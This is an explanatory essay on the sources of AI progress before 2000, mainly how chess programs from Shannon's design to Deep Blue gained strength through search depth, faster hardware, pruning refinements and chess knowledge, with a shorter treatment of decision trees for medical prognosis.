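# Sources of AI progress before 2000: data, search depth or new algorithmic ideas

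## What is the question, and what counts as data, search depth or a new idea?

Between 1970 and 2000, artificial intelligence (AI) programs went from weak to expert performance on several narrow tasks. Chess programs started at the level of a club player, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Programs that learned from patient records began to match doctors on some narrow diagnoses. Some of this improvement would have come with no change in how the programs worked, because computers became much faster and collections of recorded examples grew. Researchers also changed how the programs worked, and the dispute is over how much those changes mattered.

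The strongest sceptical claim is that AI programs improved from 1970 to 2000 mainly because they had more examples to learn from and could look further ahead, while their basic methods stayed the same. The Computer History Museum comes close to this position on chess. It says that faster computers in the 1970s made chess programs better "without any software innovation", and that Deep Blue in 1997 still used mostly the software techniques of 20 years earlier. The best-known general version is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the task by a large margin. This supports the claim only in part, because Sutton contrasts computation with human knowledge, and some of the winning methods he describes, such as the statistical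 approach to speech recognition, were new at the time.

The claim also combines two statements, that data and search depth produced most of the progress and that methods did not change. Either could be true without the other. Methods might have changed a great deal but contributed little. Or one basic method might have lasted the whole period while small improvements to it contributed more than faster machines did. Even if data and search did account for a large share of the progress, whether AI had stagnated would be a separate question.

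### A game program and a diagnostic program

The design behind most early chess programs, as *Computer Chess and Search* notes, comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began from the fact that no machine can work out every possible game. He put the number of variations from the opening position at about 10^120; a computer that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. So the program tries out moves and replies to a limited depth, which is look-ahead, and then scores each position it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without looking any further. The unit of depth is the ply, one move by one player. In a compact notation, Shannon's sample formula comes to

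score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn, and M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so no other gain can make up for losing it. The formula is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but is not guaranteed to. Shannon conceded that any chess principle probably has a counterexample.

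The program picks a move by working backwards from the scores. It assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so it picks the move that leaves White with the highest score after that reply. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves. Black's best replies leave White at +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

A four-ply sequence, also from Shannon's paper, shows why search depth matters. White moves a pawn to f3, Black moves a pawn to e5, White moves another pawn to g4, and Black's queen moves to h4 with checkmate. A program that looks three plies ahead from the start stops after the pawn reaches g4. Neither side has lost a piece by then, so counting pieces doesn't reveal the danger. With one more ply, the program finds the mate. But at Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves per position, four plies already produce 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play.

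The diagnostic program works differently. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) treats diagnosis as classification, in which the program uses recorded facts about a patient to assign the patient to one of a fixed set of classes, such as diseases or therapies. The program uses a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. A learning program builds the tree from training cases, records of patients whose class doctors already know.

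A real tree from the period had three questions. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients. From these records the statisticians Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone grew a test for the risk of death within 30 days, which the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* describes as more accurate than any other test then available. With the thresholds that TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees* gives, it runs:

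1. Did the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours stay above 91? If not, the risk is high.
2. If it did, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a form of abnormally fast heartbeat? If yes, the risk is high; if no, it is low.

Strictly speaking, this is prognosis, because doctors already knew what the patients had. A tree for diagnosis has the same form, with diseases at the ends of the branches.

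### Measuring improvement: the Elo scale

Chess has an unusually good yardstick in the rating system that Arpad Elo designed. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast of the score. In the form that *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017) uses,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is a player's rating minus the opponent's and E is the share of the points that the player should win, with a draw worth half a point. Take a lead of 200 points. Then 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should score 76 points out of 100.

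An average club player is rated roughly 1500 and players of national level above 2000, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts masters at 2200, grandmasters at 2500 and Kasparov's peak at 2851. Chess programs improved by roughly 1,300 points, the gap between a 1500 player and a 2800 player. By the formula, the weaker of those two players could expect about one point in 1,800 games.

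The Elo scale measures only differences between players who share opponents. Regan counts at most a few hundred games in 40 years of notable matches between humans and computers under tournament conditions, so early machine ratings have wide margins of error. Whether progress looks explosive or steady also depends on the measure. Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that as a chess program's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating grows only linearly. Diagnosis has no comparable common scale. Accuracy is usually tested as the share of correct answers on cases not used to build the tree, and results for different diseases are hard to compare.

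### The possible sources of progress

**Data** means the recorded examples available to a program. For a diagnostic program, these are mainly training cases, and the collection can grow by adding patients or recording more about each one. A chess program can draw on stored games and openings. Shannon already suggested keeping a few hundred standard openings in memory.

**Computing power** is the number of operations a program can use on a task. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses this measure instead of money spent on hardware. Faster chips, more processors and more time per move all increase computing power.

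**Search depth** is the number of plies a game program looks ahead. Nothing in a finished decision tree corresponds directly to this, but Quinlan reports that one early tree-building program looked ahead through possible trees much as a chess program looks ahead through moves.

**Hand-written knowledge** is whatever people put into a program directly, such as the value of 9 for a queen in Shannon's chess formula or the if-then rules of the medical "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s. It is slow to produce. Quinlan estimates that interviewing a specialist yields a few rules per working day, while a complex task may need hundreds or thousands. At three rules a day, a thousand rules take about 330 working days.

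**New methods** are changes of procedure. When they give better results from the same computing power and data, the gain is algorithmic progress.

These categories overlap. The weights in an evaluation function count as hand-written knowledge if a chess player supplies them, but Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had a program adjust its own weights by playing against another version of itself. Those weights came from data and computing power, through a learning method.

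Search depth leaks worst of all, because it is partly a result of the other sources. If each extra ply multiplies the work by a factor b, then d plies cost about b^d positions, and a program that can afford N positions reaches a depth of

d ≈ log N / log b

Thompson and colleagues calculate that with ten moves to consider at each ply, a program must search 10,000 positions to look four plies ahead and 1,000,000 to look six ahead. A faster machine raises N, the number of positions the program can search, while a better method lowers b, the effective branching factor. Regan puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at 30 to 40. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips replies that cannot change the choice of move, lowers the effective branching factor to about 6 at best, and later heuristics lower it to below 2.

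Suppose a machine can examine one million positions per move. With an effective branching factor b of 32, it can search four plies ahead. On the same hardware, it can search seven plies with b at 6, with some time to spare, and almost twenty with b at 2. To get from four plies to seven with b still at 32, the machine would have to run 32^3, or about 33,000, times faster. So we cannot tell from a record of deeper-searching programs winning more games alone whether faster machines or better methods were responsible. Programs that get b below 2 use heuristics that search most moves to a reduced depth, so their twenty plies are less thorough than twenty plies of every legal move.

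### Dividing the credit

A common approach, which Grace suggests, is to estimate software progress by subtracting hardware's approximate contribution from the total improvement. This works well if a better method helps equally on every machine. If it doesn't, the result depends on which change is counted first. Suppose an old method scores 10 on a small computer and 20 on a large one, while a new method scores 10 on the small computer and 40 on the large one. If the computer is replaced first, hardware contributes 10 points and the method 20. If the method is replaced first, it contributes nothing and hardware contributes all 30.

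Research on recent systems suggests that this problem arises in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the subtraction to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as whatever the measured inputs don't explain, and argues that it misdescribes AI because many algorithmic gains have been greater at larger scales. The supporting experiments concern language models built long after 2000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most of the individual improvements they tested gave small savings in computing power that stayed about the same at every scale. But switching from one neural-network design, the LSTM, to another, the Transformer, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9 at an undemanding performance target and by a factor of 29 at a stricter one. They also showed that the measured rate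 of progress can look exponential against one reference method and zero against another. Any division of credit for the years 1970 to 2000 has to face the same difficulty, although none of this work measures those years.

### Three senses of "new idea"

People who say that the basic methods stayed the same, and people who deny it, often mean different things by an idea.

A *new principle* changes the kind of thing a program does. Two examples are choosing moves by looking ahead and scoring positions, and learning a diagnostic tree from cases instead of writing down a specialist's rules.

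A *refinement* keeps a method's principle and makes the method more efficient, more accurate or more widely usable. Alpha-beta pruning is a refinement because it reduces the program's work without changing its choice of move. Several descendants of the early tree-learning programs in Quinlan's history are also refinements. For example, ACLS could handle attributes with whole-number values, and ASSISTANT added continuous measurements.

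An *adaptation to larger machines* is an idea that gives its full benefit only once the hardware suits it. Regan's account of "bitboards" describes one. Since the late 1950s, programmers had discussed storing the position of each piece as a string of 64 ones and zeros, one per square. When processors began to handle 64 bits at a time, a program could update a rook's possible moves in two machine cycles, and bitboards decisively outperformed the alternatives.

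The borders between these categories are open to argument. Quinlan's program ID3 dropped the computationally demanding look-ahead of its ancestor and chose each question by how much information the answer would yield. Quinlan places both programs in one family, which suggests that ID3 was a refinement, but its rule for choosing questions was new and central to the procedure.

The answer to the main question depends on which of these senses is meant. If only principles count, the claim is easier to defend, because both standard cases have roots before 1970. Shannon's design dates from 1950, Samuel's learning program from 1959, and the ancestor of ID3 from 1966. The general strategy was also old. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2009) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that the central idea before 1962 was to find heuristics that keep a trial-and-error search from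 spreading too widely. If refinements count too, the chess record contains many more new ideas. The Computer History Museum article that describes improvement without innovation also lists better ways of ordering the search, memory for positions already examined, and databases of openings and endgames. With adaptations, it may be impossible to say whether the machine or the idea was responsible. Bitboards, for example, owed their decisive advantage to the 64-bit processor, but a chess program could get that advantage from the processor only by using bitboards.

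## How did chess programs come to look further ahead?

For several years around 1970, chess programs barely came to look any further ahead. A program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon reached Class C, the grade just below the median for tournament players, and by 1973 no program had held a stable rating above it. In *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Hans Berliner, a chess master writing a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that five years with almost no gain in strength meant that the standard design was close to its limits. Programs of this design, which was Shannon's, looked ahead to a set depth and then scored the positions.

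The best programs of 1974 looked five plies ahead, while Berliner judged from his own play that a master must look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. Searching that far took too much computation, because every two extra plies multiplied the work by about 20. The two leading programs had an effective branching factor of 5 to 6, and at 5.5 a 14-ply search would examine about 23 billion positions. Berliner wanted to examine 5,000, which would require a branching factor below 1.9.

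### The horizon effect and CAPS-II

Berliner also described a fault that searching deeper would not cure, which he named the horizon effect. An event one ply beyond the set depth does not affect the score, as with Shannon's four-ply checkmate. A move that delays a bad event beyond that depth can therefore improve the score while making the position worse.

In one of Berliner's examples, the program searches three plies and White's bishop is in danger. If the bishop retreats at once, a Black pawn advances and traps it, and the program detects the loss. But White can first push a pawn that Black has to capture, and then retreat the bishop. Those moves use up the three plies, and at that point no capture wins the bishop, so the program scores it as safe and gives up the pawn for nothing. On the next turn the threat remains, and the program searches for another delay, such as giving up a rook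 for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this five or six moves in a row, until a winning position became hopeless.

He also found the reverse fault. A three-ply program with a pawn close to promotion pushes it immediately, because that wins a knight for the pawn within the horizon. If the program had made two bishop moves first, it would have forced the pawn through to become a queen. As a partial remedy, Greenblatt's program checked each new best line two plies deeper, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not those that took two.

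Berliner's own remedy was to use chess knowledge to choose what to search. His program, CAPS-II, recorded each piece's jobs, such as defending another piece or guarding a square to which the king could escape. A piece with two defensive jobs was a target, since it could not do both. The program then set a goal for the position, such as attack or defence, and generated only moves that served it. When a line failed, CAPS-II passed back a description of the pieces, squares and paths involved, and used this to work out whether the last move had caused the failure. If not, it tried only moves that might interfere with the opponent's attack, whereas an ordinary program would have tried the legal moves one by one.

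This brought the branching factor down to between 1.5 and 3. Berliner tested CAPS-II on 200 problems from a book of chess tactics, with five minutes for each, against TECH, a program that searched exhaustively. His results for the 196 problems without partial credit add up as follows:

| Depth of the solution in plies | Problems | Solved by TECH | Solved by CAPS-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 87 | 82 | 55 |
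| 5 | 28 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 or more | 81 | 0 | 24 |

CAPS-II got this far while examining about 4.5 positions per second, so knowledge could replace a great deal of search. But it missed more than a third of the shallow problems, and missing one shallow threat is often enough to lose a game. Berliner conceded that CAPS-II played complete games worse than his previous program, though he expected more programming to fix that.

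### Full-width search on faster machines

To support his argument, Berliner pointed to the annual computer championships, where programs that searched a selection of moves had beaten programs that searched them all. But the reigning champions, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, who had won in 1971, 1972 and 1973, replaced selective search with full-width search in their new program of 1973, Chess 4.0. Full-width search considers every legal move down to a set depth. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, calls this change a major turning point and links it to the speed of the new computers. In January 1974, two months before the date on Berliner's thesis, Chess 4.0 tied for third place in a tournament with 50 human players, with a performance rating of 1736.

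A faster computer then allowed a fairly clean test of the approach. In 1976 Slate and Atkin entered the same version of Chess 4.5 that had competed in 1975, but ran it on a large Control Data Cyber 170. Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, reports that it won all five of its games in a California tournament against people rated between 1693 and 1784. Slate and Atkin had thought it a Class C player, and one opponent it beat called it the "strongest 1572 player" he had ever seen. Five games is a small sample, but in February 1977, on the more powerful Cyber 176, the program won the Minnesota Open against Class A and expert players. Berliner had written that without a thorough cure for the horizon effect a program would never play master chess, and probably not Class A chess either. His forecast about Class A chess proved wrong in less than three years.

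Chess 4.7 examined 3,600 positions per second on the Cyber 176. In December 1978 it lost to Belle, which examined about 5,000. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories had built Belle specially for chess, and by the early 1980s it was examining about 100,000 positions per second, enough to search about eight plies ahead. According to Regan, Belle and Cray Blitz, a program for Cray supercomputers, earned the first provisional ratings at master level, above 2200. Berliner himself turned to parallel hardware, and in 1988 his machine HiTech became the first that observers recognised as stronger than 2400. In the same year Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built separately, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Some of its builders then moved to IBM and developed it into Deep Blue.

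| Year | Program or machine | Positions per second | Typical depth in plies | Rating at the time | Regan's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Greenblatt's program and its rivals | – | 5 | Class C | – |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 3,600 | – | – | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | about 100,000 | 8 | above 2200 | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1983 | Cray Blitz | – | – | above 2200 | 2265 ± 350 |
| 1988 | HiTech | – | – | above 2400 | 2495 ± 270 |
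| 1988 | Deep Thought | 700,000 | – | 2552 | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1993 | Deep Thought 2 | 3 to 5 million | 11 | about 2600 | 2720 ± 210 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 126 million | 12.2 | – | 2850 ± 190 |

For the last column, Regan had a much stronger modern program judge the moves that each machine played in a particular match or tournament, then converted their quality into a rating that doesn't depend on who won. The margins are wide because each estimate uses a few hundred moves at most. Still, the estimates broadly agree with the ratings of the time, and both rise with speed and depth.

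In the early 1980s, Slate and Frey wrote that the technical side of chess programming had changed little since 1978. They credited the improvement to hardware and "software finesse". This is good evidence for the sceptical view of those few years because it comes from one of the leading programmers.

The positions-per-second column reflects both the general progress of computers and the work of chess-machine designers. Belle's speed came partly from generating moves with special circuits. Deep Blue's chips used a descendant of the same design, an eight-by-eight array of logic circuits that mirrors the chessboard. The array works out all the possible moves at once and picks one to try. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that a redesigned chip on a finer manufacturing process could examine 30 million positions per second, compared with 2 to 2.5 million for the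 chips that beat Kasparov.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the 1997 machine divided the work. One processor searched the first few plies and handed the resulting positions to 29 others. These searched a few plies more and passed their positions to the chess chips, which usually searched the last four or five plies. Running without a pause, the machine's 480 chips could have examined about a billion positions per second, but it averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the match because it was hard to keep so many chips usefully busy. At that rate, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions, as many as Berliner's figures imply for 14 plies.

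Deep Blue searched every line to about 12 plies to guard against simple errors, and followed forcing lines much further. Its builders began to want this deeper search after Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated deeper than the machine. Berliner was right that strong play needs very deep calculation of a few lines, but wrong to think that full-width search could not be extended far enough to support it.

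### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Programmers call Shannon's rule minimax. It says that White should play the move that leaves White with the highest score after Black's best reply. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers are White's scores after each reply.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Black's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
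| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +7 | +8 | +1 |
| C | +6 | +2 | +9 | +2 |

White plays A. Plain minimax scores all nine positions to find this out. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with six:

1. The program scores all three replies to A. White is now sure of at least +3.
2. It scores the first reply to B and gets +1. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth +1 at most. B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies.
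3. It scores the first reply to C and gets +6, which settles nothing. The second gives +2, which rules C out, and the program skips the third.

Alpha is the +3 that White is already guaranteed. Beta is the corresponding limit for Black. Suppose this whole tree follows one of Black's earlier moves, and Black has already found a different move that holds White to +2. Once the program finds that A gives White +3, it can abandon the tree without looking at B or C, because Black would play the other move instead.

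How much the method saves depends on the order of the moves. If the +2 reply to C had come first, the program would have scored only five positions. If it had taken White's moves in the order B, C, A, and looked at the highest-scoring replies first, it would have scored all nine. With the best possible order, and b moves in every position, a search of d plies scores

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and then down. In the small tree, that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to reject a bad move. The program has to try every move for one side but only one for the other, so the tree spreads out fully at only every second ply.

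With 35 moves per position, an eight-ply search without pruning has to score 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Ideal alpha-beta pruning reduces this to 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. At Chess 4.7's speed of 3,600 positions per second, the full search would take 20 years and the ideal alpha-beta search 14 minutes. At Belle's speed of 100,000 positions per second, the ideal search would take half a minute, which fits the eight plies it managed in practice.

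The square root of 35 is 5.9, so each extra ply multiplies the work of an ideal alpha-beta search by about six. Six is the top of the range Berliner reported for the leading programs of his day, which saved work by discarding moves that looked bad. If a full-width program could order its moves well enough, its work would grow at about the same rate per ply, and it would not risk discarding the right move.

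### The refinements and their dates

Most of the other techniques either improve the order in which the program searches moves or change where the search stops. Six of the eight main components, counting minimax and alpha-beta, date from before 1970.

| Technique | First appearance | Use in later programs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1950 or earlier | Universal |
| Quiescence search | 1950, as a proposal by Shannon | Universal, with growing refinement |
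| Alpha-beta pruning | Late 1950s | Universal |
| Killer moves | 1960s | Common by 1974 |
| Transposition table | 1967, in Greenblatt's program | Chess 4.x and most successors |
| Iterative deepening | About 1969 | Nearly universal |
| Singular extensions | 1988 | Deep Thought and Deep Blue |
| Null-move pruning | Late 1980s | Many programs of the 1990s, but not Deep Blue |

**Iterative deepening** means searching one ply deep, then starting again at two plies, then three, until time runs out. The repetition adds little time. If each round takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier rounds together take only a fifth as long as the last. The program always has a move ready, and it can start each round with the best move from the previous one, which is the ordering alpha-beta needs.

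A **transposition table** stores positions a program has already searched. White can play a pawn to e4 and then a knight to f3, or the knight first, and if Black's replies are the same, both lines reach the same position. A program without a table searches everything after that position twice. Regan explains that a program can recognise the repeat with little computation by giving every combination of piece and square its own random 64-bit number and combining the numbers for all the pieces on the board into a single key. When a piece moves, the program updates the key using only the few numbers involved. Under the key, it stores the position's score and the depth to which it searched. If the earlier search was deep enough, the program can skip the whole branch when the position comes up again.

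The **killer moves** heuristic relies on the fact that one strong reply often defeats many different moves. If White's queen check refutes Black's first try, the program tries the same check first against Black's other moves. Berliner discussed a position in which this would quickly dismiss the next 15 or so moves. He objected that the program was still trying Black's moves blindly, and would be lucky to find the only defence before it had tried half of them. His causality facility was supposed to go straight to the defence. The killer heuristic does not analyse the threat, but it needs almost no computation per position and works with any evaluation function.

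These three techniques strengthen one another because a short early round fills the table with good moves that improve the move order in the next round. None of the three was new in 1973. Frey reports that Slate and Atkin made the transposition table more efficient for Chess 4.6 in 1977. This counts as refinement by the standards of the opening section.

**Quiescence search** deals with the positions at the end of a line. If a program stopped just after a queen captured a defended pawn, the capture would look like a gain. So the program continues with captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet enough to score. Programs of the early 1970s usually followed only captures, which is why the trapped bishop in Berliner's example looked safe. Chess 4.6 added more checks in 1977. By 1997, Deep Blue's chips could also extend this part of the search when a pawn was about to promote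 or a piece was undefended. Programmers made many common forms of the horizon effect rarer but never eliminated it.

**Singular extensions** carry the search further along forced lines. When one move is much better than every alternative, the outcome depends on that move, so the program examines it more deeply. Extending every such line in full would make the search endless. Campbell and colleagues therefore had Deep Blue give a line credit for each forced move, in units as small as a quarter of a ply, and extend the search only when enough credit had built up. Deep Blue tracked credit separately for the two players. In two test positions, a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some lines to a depth of about 40. The extensions made the full-width search roughly two plies shallower.

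**Null-move pruning** relies on the fact that making a move is nearly always better than passing. The program lets one side pass and searches the result to a reduced depth. If that side's position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the program drops the branch. Unlike alpha-beta, this can cause errors, because in some endgames every available move does harm and a player would rather pass. Regan names it as one of two heuristics that account for much of the gain in strength that came from software. The other, searching low-ranked moves less deeply, spread mainly after 2000. Deep Blue's designers knew of null-move pruning but thought the evidence too thin to build it into hardware, and used null moves only to detect threats. The most famous result of the period therefore did not depend on this pruning technique, which later programs relied on heavily.

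In 1990 experts still disagreed about how far deeper search could take chess programs. Berliner and his colleagues concluded from experiments that searching deeper without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions past 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. Deep Blue also had a far richer evaluation function than Deep Thought, so its victory does not show that depth alone would have been enough.

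### What a faster machine buys

If a machine becomes S times faster, a program with an effective branching factor of b gains log S / log b plies. The same increase in speed therefore buys very different amounts of depth:

| Effective branching factor | Extra plies from a machine 1,000 times faster | Extra plies from the 35,000-fold rise in speed from Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (no pruning) | 1.9 | 2.9 |
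| 6 (near-ideal alpha-beta) | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 (alpha-beta with riskier pruning) | 6.3 | 9.5 |

Deep Blue's record fits the middle row. It searched 23 billion positions in three minutes and could have searched about 14 plies deep without its extensions, which implies a branching factor of about 5.4.

Pruning that cuts the branching factor from 35 to 6 therefore doubles the number of plies gained from any given increase in speed. Faster hardware also increases the gain from pruning. In three minutes at the speed of Chess 4.7 in 1978, a program could search 3.8 plies with a branching factor of 35 and 7.5 with a factor of 6, a gain of 3.7 plies. At the speed of Deep Blue in 1997, the figures are 6.7 and 13.3, a gain of 6.6 plies.

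## How much of chess programs' gain came from faster machines?

Because pruning and faster machines each made the other worth more, hardware's share of the gain depends on which change enters the calculation first. To see how much this matters, imagine that researchers run an old program and a new one on both an old machine and a new one, and get these ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
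| Old program | 2000 | 2300 |
| New program | 2150 | 2600 |

The total gain is 600 points. If the machine changes first, the old program rises from 2000 to 2300, so hardware adds 300 points and the new program adds the other 300. If the program changes first, it adds 150 points and the new machine adds 450. Averaged over the two orders, hardware accounts for 375 points, or 62.5%, and software for 225.

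The two answers differ by 150 points because that part of the gain needs both changes. The machine alone adds 300 points and the program alone adds 150, but together they add 600, which is 150 more than the sum. Averaging splits this extra 150 equally between them, which is only a convention. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, counts it separately as the gain from software that suits bigger computers. Bitboards are an example of such software, because they needed 64-bit processors to be effective.

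Christiano also proposed measuring the gain in computing power instead of rating points. One match would show how little computing power the new program needs to beat the old program running on the old machine. The other would show how much the old program needs to beat the new program running on a modern machine. The two results can differ widely. In Christiano's illustration, the new program wins with 1% of the old machine's power, a hundredfold reduction, while the old program would need 10,000 times the modern machine's power.

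In practice, it is hard to get all four ratings. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tried to test an old program on a new machine. Hippke played Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had won the world computer championship in 1992, against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the past decade. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. The Elo formula cannot turn a score of zero into a rating, so the test showed only that the gap was huge.

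### What an extra ply was worth

People usually estimate the gain from better software by subtracting hardware's contribution from the total, which requires knowing roughly how many rating points extra speed is worth. In a newsgroup post, *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed estimating this by playing a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper, then repeating the match at greater depths. Ernst Heinz, who worked on the chess program DarkThought, replied that Ken Thompson had already run such matches with Belle, and posted a summary of the best-known experiments.

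In Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, versions of Belle that searched 3 to 8 plies each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, 100 games in all. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which by the Elo formula is a gap of 241 points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. The average over all five matches was 246 points per ply. Thompson and Joe Condon then played every pair of versions against each other, again with 20 games per pair. That took 300 games, and the average fell to 217. (Heinz gives the range as 3 to 9 plies, but 300 games fit the six versions from 4 to 9.)

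Later writers give Belle's gain as either 200 or 250 points per ply. The higher figure matches the first experiment. It also fits the computer scientist Monroe Newborn's rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, searching one ply deeper in the same time requires about 2.46 doublings, which would add 246 points. Condon and Thompson found that this rule held from 4 to 6 plies and that ratings rose more slowly beyond. Grace reports the lower figure, a rounder summary, for ratings between 1400 and 2000.

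James Gillogly had found a much steeper gain with TECH, the exhaustive searcher that Berliner used as a rival to CAPS-II. Gillogly (1981), in *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, recalled that TECH gained 80 points when its time for 50 moves rose from two hours to two and a half, and another 80 when it rose to three. That is 160 points for one and a half times the thinking time, or about 270 per doubling. But TECH played at Class D level, one grade below Greenblatt's program, and Gillogly expected the gain to level off a few grades higher.

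The table converts the results of the studies in Heinz's summary to a common scale. Where the researchers measured the gain per ply, the figure in the last column is based on the assumption that each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5.

| Year | Program | Games | Reported gain in points | Points per doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 100 | 246 per ply | 100 |
| 1983 | Belle | 300 | 217 per ply | 88 |
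| 1988 | TechMate | 6,882 | 156 per doubling | 156 |
| 1990 | HiTech | 1,056, shared with LoTech | 195 per ply | 79 |
| 1990 | LoTech | 1,056, shared with HiTech | 232 per ply | 94 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 109 per doubling | 109 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | about 200 per ply | 81 |

Most of these figures lie between 80 and 110 points per doubling, which is good agreement for programs from five different teams, but the individual matches are weak evidence. If the deeper version wins 15 games out of 20, the score implies a lead of 191 points, but the 95% range runs from about 40 to 480. Heinz calculated that it takes about 500 games to measure a difference of 70 points with confidence, and about 1,000 for a difference of 40 to 50. Even for Zugzwang, with 50 games per match, the 95% range for the average gain was 76 to 143.

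### Chess knowledge against search depth

The experiment with HiTech also measured what depth could not replace. Berliner, Goetsch and colleagues (1990), in *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*, compared HiTech with LoTech, a version that scored positions by material, the centrality of the pieces and pawn structure, but had no knowledge of king safety and other specialised matters. They set up six versions of each program, searching 4 to 9 plies, and had all twelve play one another in 16-game matches. Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz, posted the results in Arsenault's discussion. Each version could score at most 176 points:

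| Depth in plies | LoTech's score | HiTech's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 33 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 68.5 |
| 6 | 56.5 | 101.5 |
| 7 | 79 | 124.5 |
| 8 | 105.5 | 154.5 |
| 9 | 129 | 168.5 |

HiTech did about as well at six plies as LoTech did at eight, and about as well at seven as LoTech did at nine. The knowledge LoTech lacked was therefore worth nearly two plies. If each ply takes six times as much work, LoTech would have needed a machine about 36 times faster to make up for it. Two plies fits the results better than Hyatt's estimate of three, which he based on judging LoTech at nine plies to be level with HiTech at six. LoTech won that match by 9.5 to 6.5 and was well ahead in total points.

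Berliner and colleagues concluded that once one program is far enough ahead in knowledge, small increases in depth cannot close the gap. Their scores support this only in part. LoTech gained more from each extra ply than HiTech did, and two extra plies closed the gap. HiTech's knowledge was worth only about one ply at a depth of four plies, but it became more valuable with depth, at least up to seven plies. The matches also fixed search depth rather than thinking time. On an ordinary computer, the extra knowledge would take time to calculate, so the program would search less deeply.

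### Diminishing returns and inflated self-play

If each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last, an estimate based on weak programs will overstate how much faster machines helped strong ones. The early studies did not establish whether this happens. In the second Belle experiment, and again with HiTech, gains seemed to shrink from a search depth of about six plies. Zugzwang's gains did not shrink over nine doublings, and The Turk's winning percentages rose from six plies onwards. None of these trends was statistically reliable. Andreas Junghanns and his colleagues, who ran the experiment with The Turk, thought the decline was real but hidden by the programs' frequent errors and unusually long games against themselves. Heinz did not find their evidence convincing.

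Newborn instead counted how often a deeper search changes the program's choice of move. In 1997 he and Hyatt had the chess program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. At each ply from 9 to 14, Crafty switched to a new best move in about 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline as the depth increased. These counts don't measure how much better the new moves were.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) gives clearer evidence, from a much later program tested over a far wider range of speeds. It started with Stockfish 8 searching 17.5 million positions per move, played it against a copy with half the time, and kept halving. Results from single halvings were noisy, so the table averages them in groups of three.

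| Positions per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
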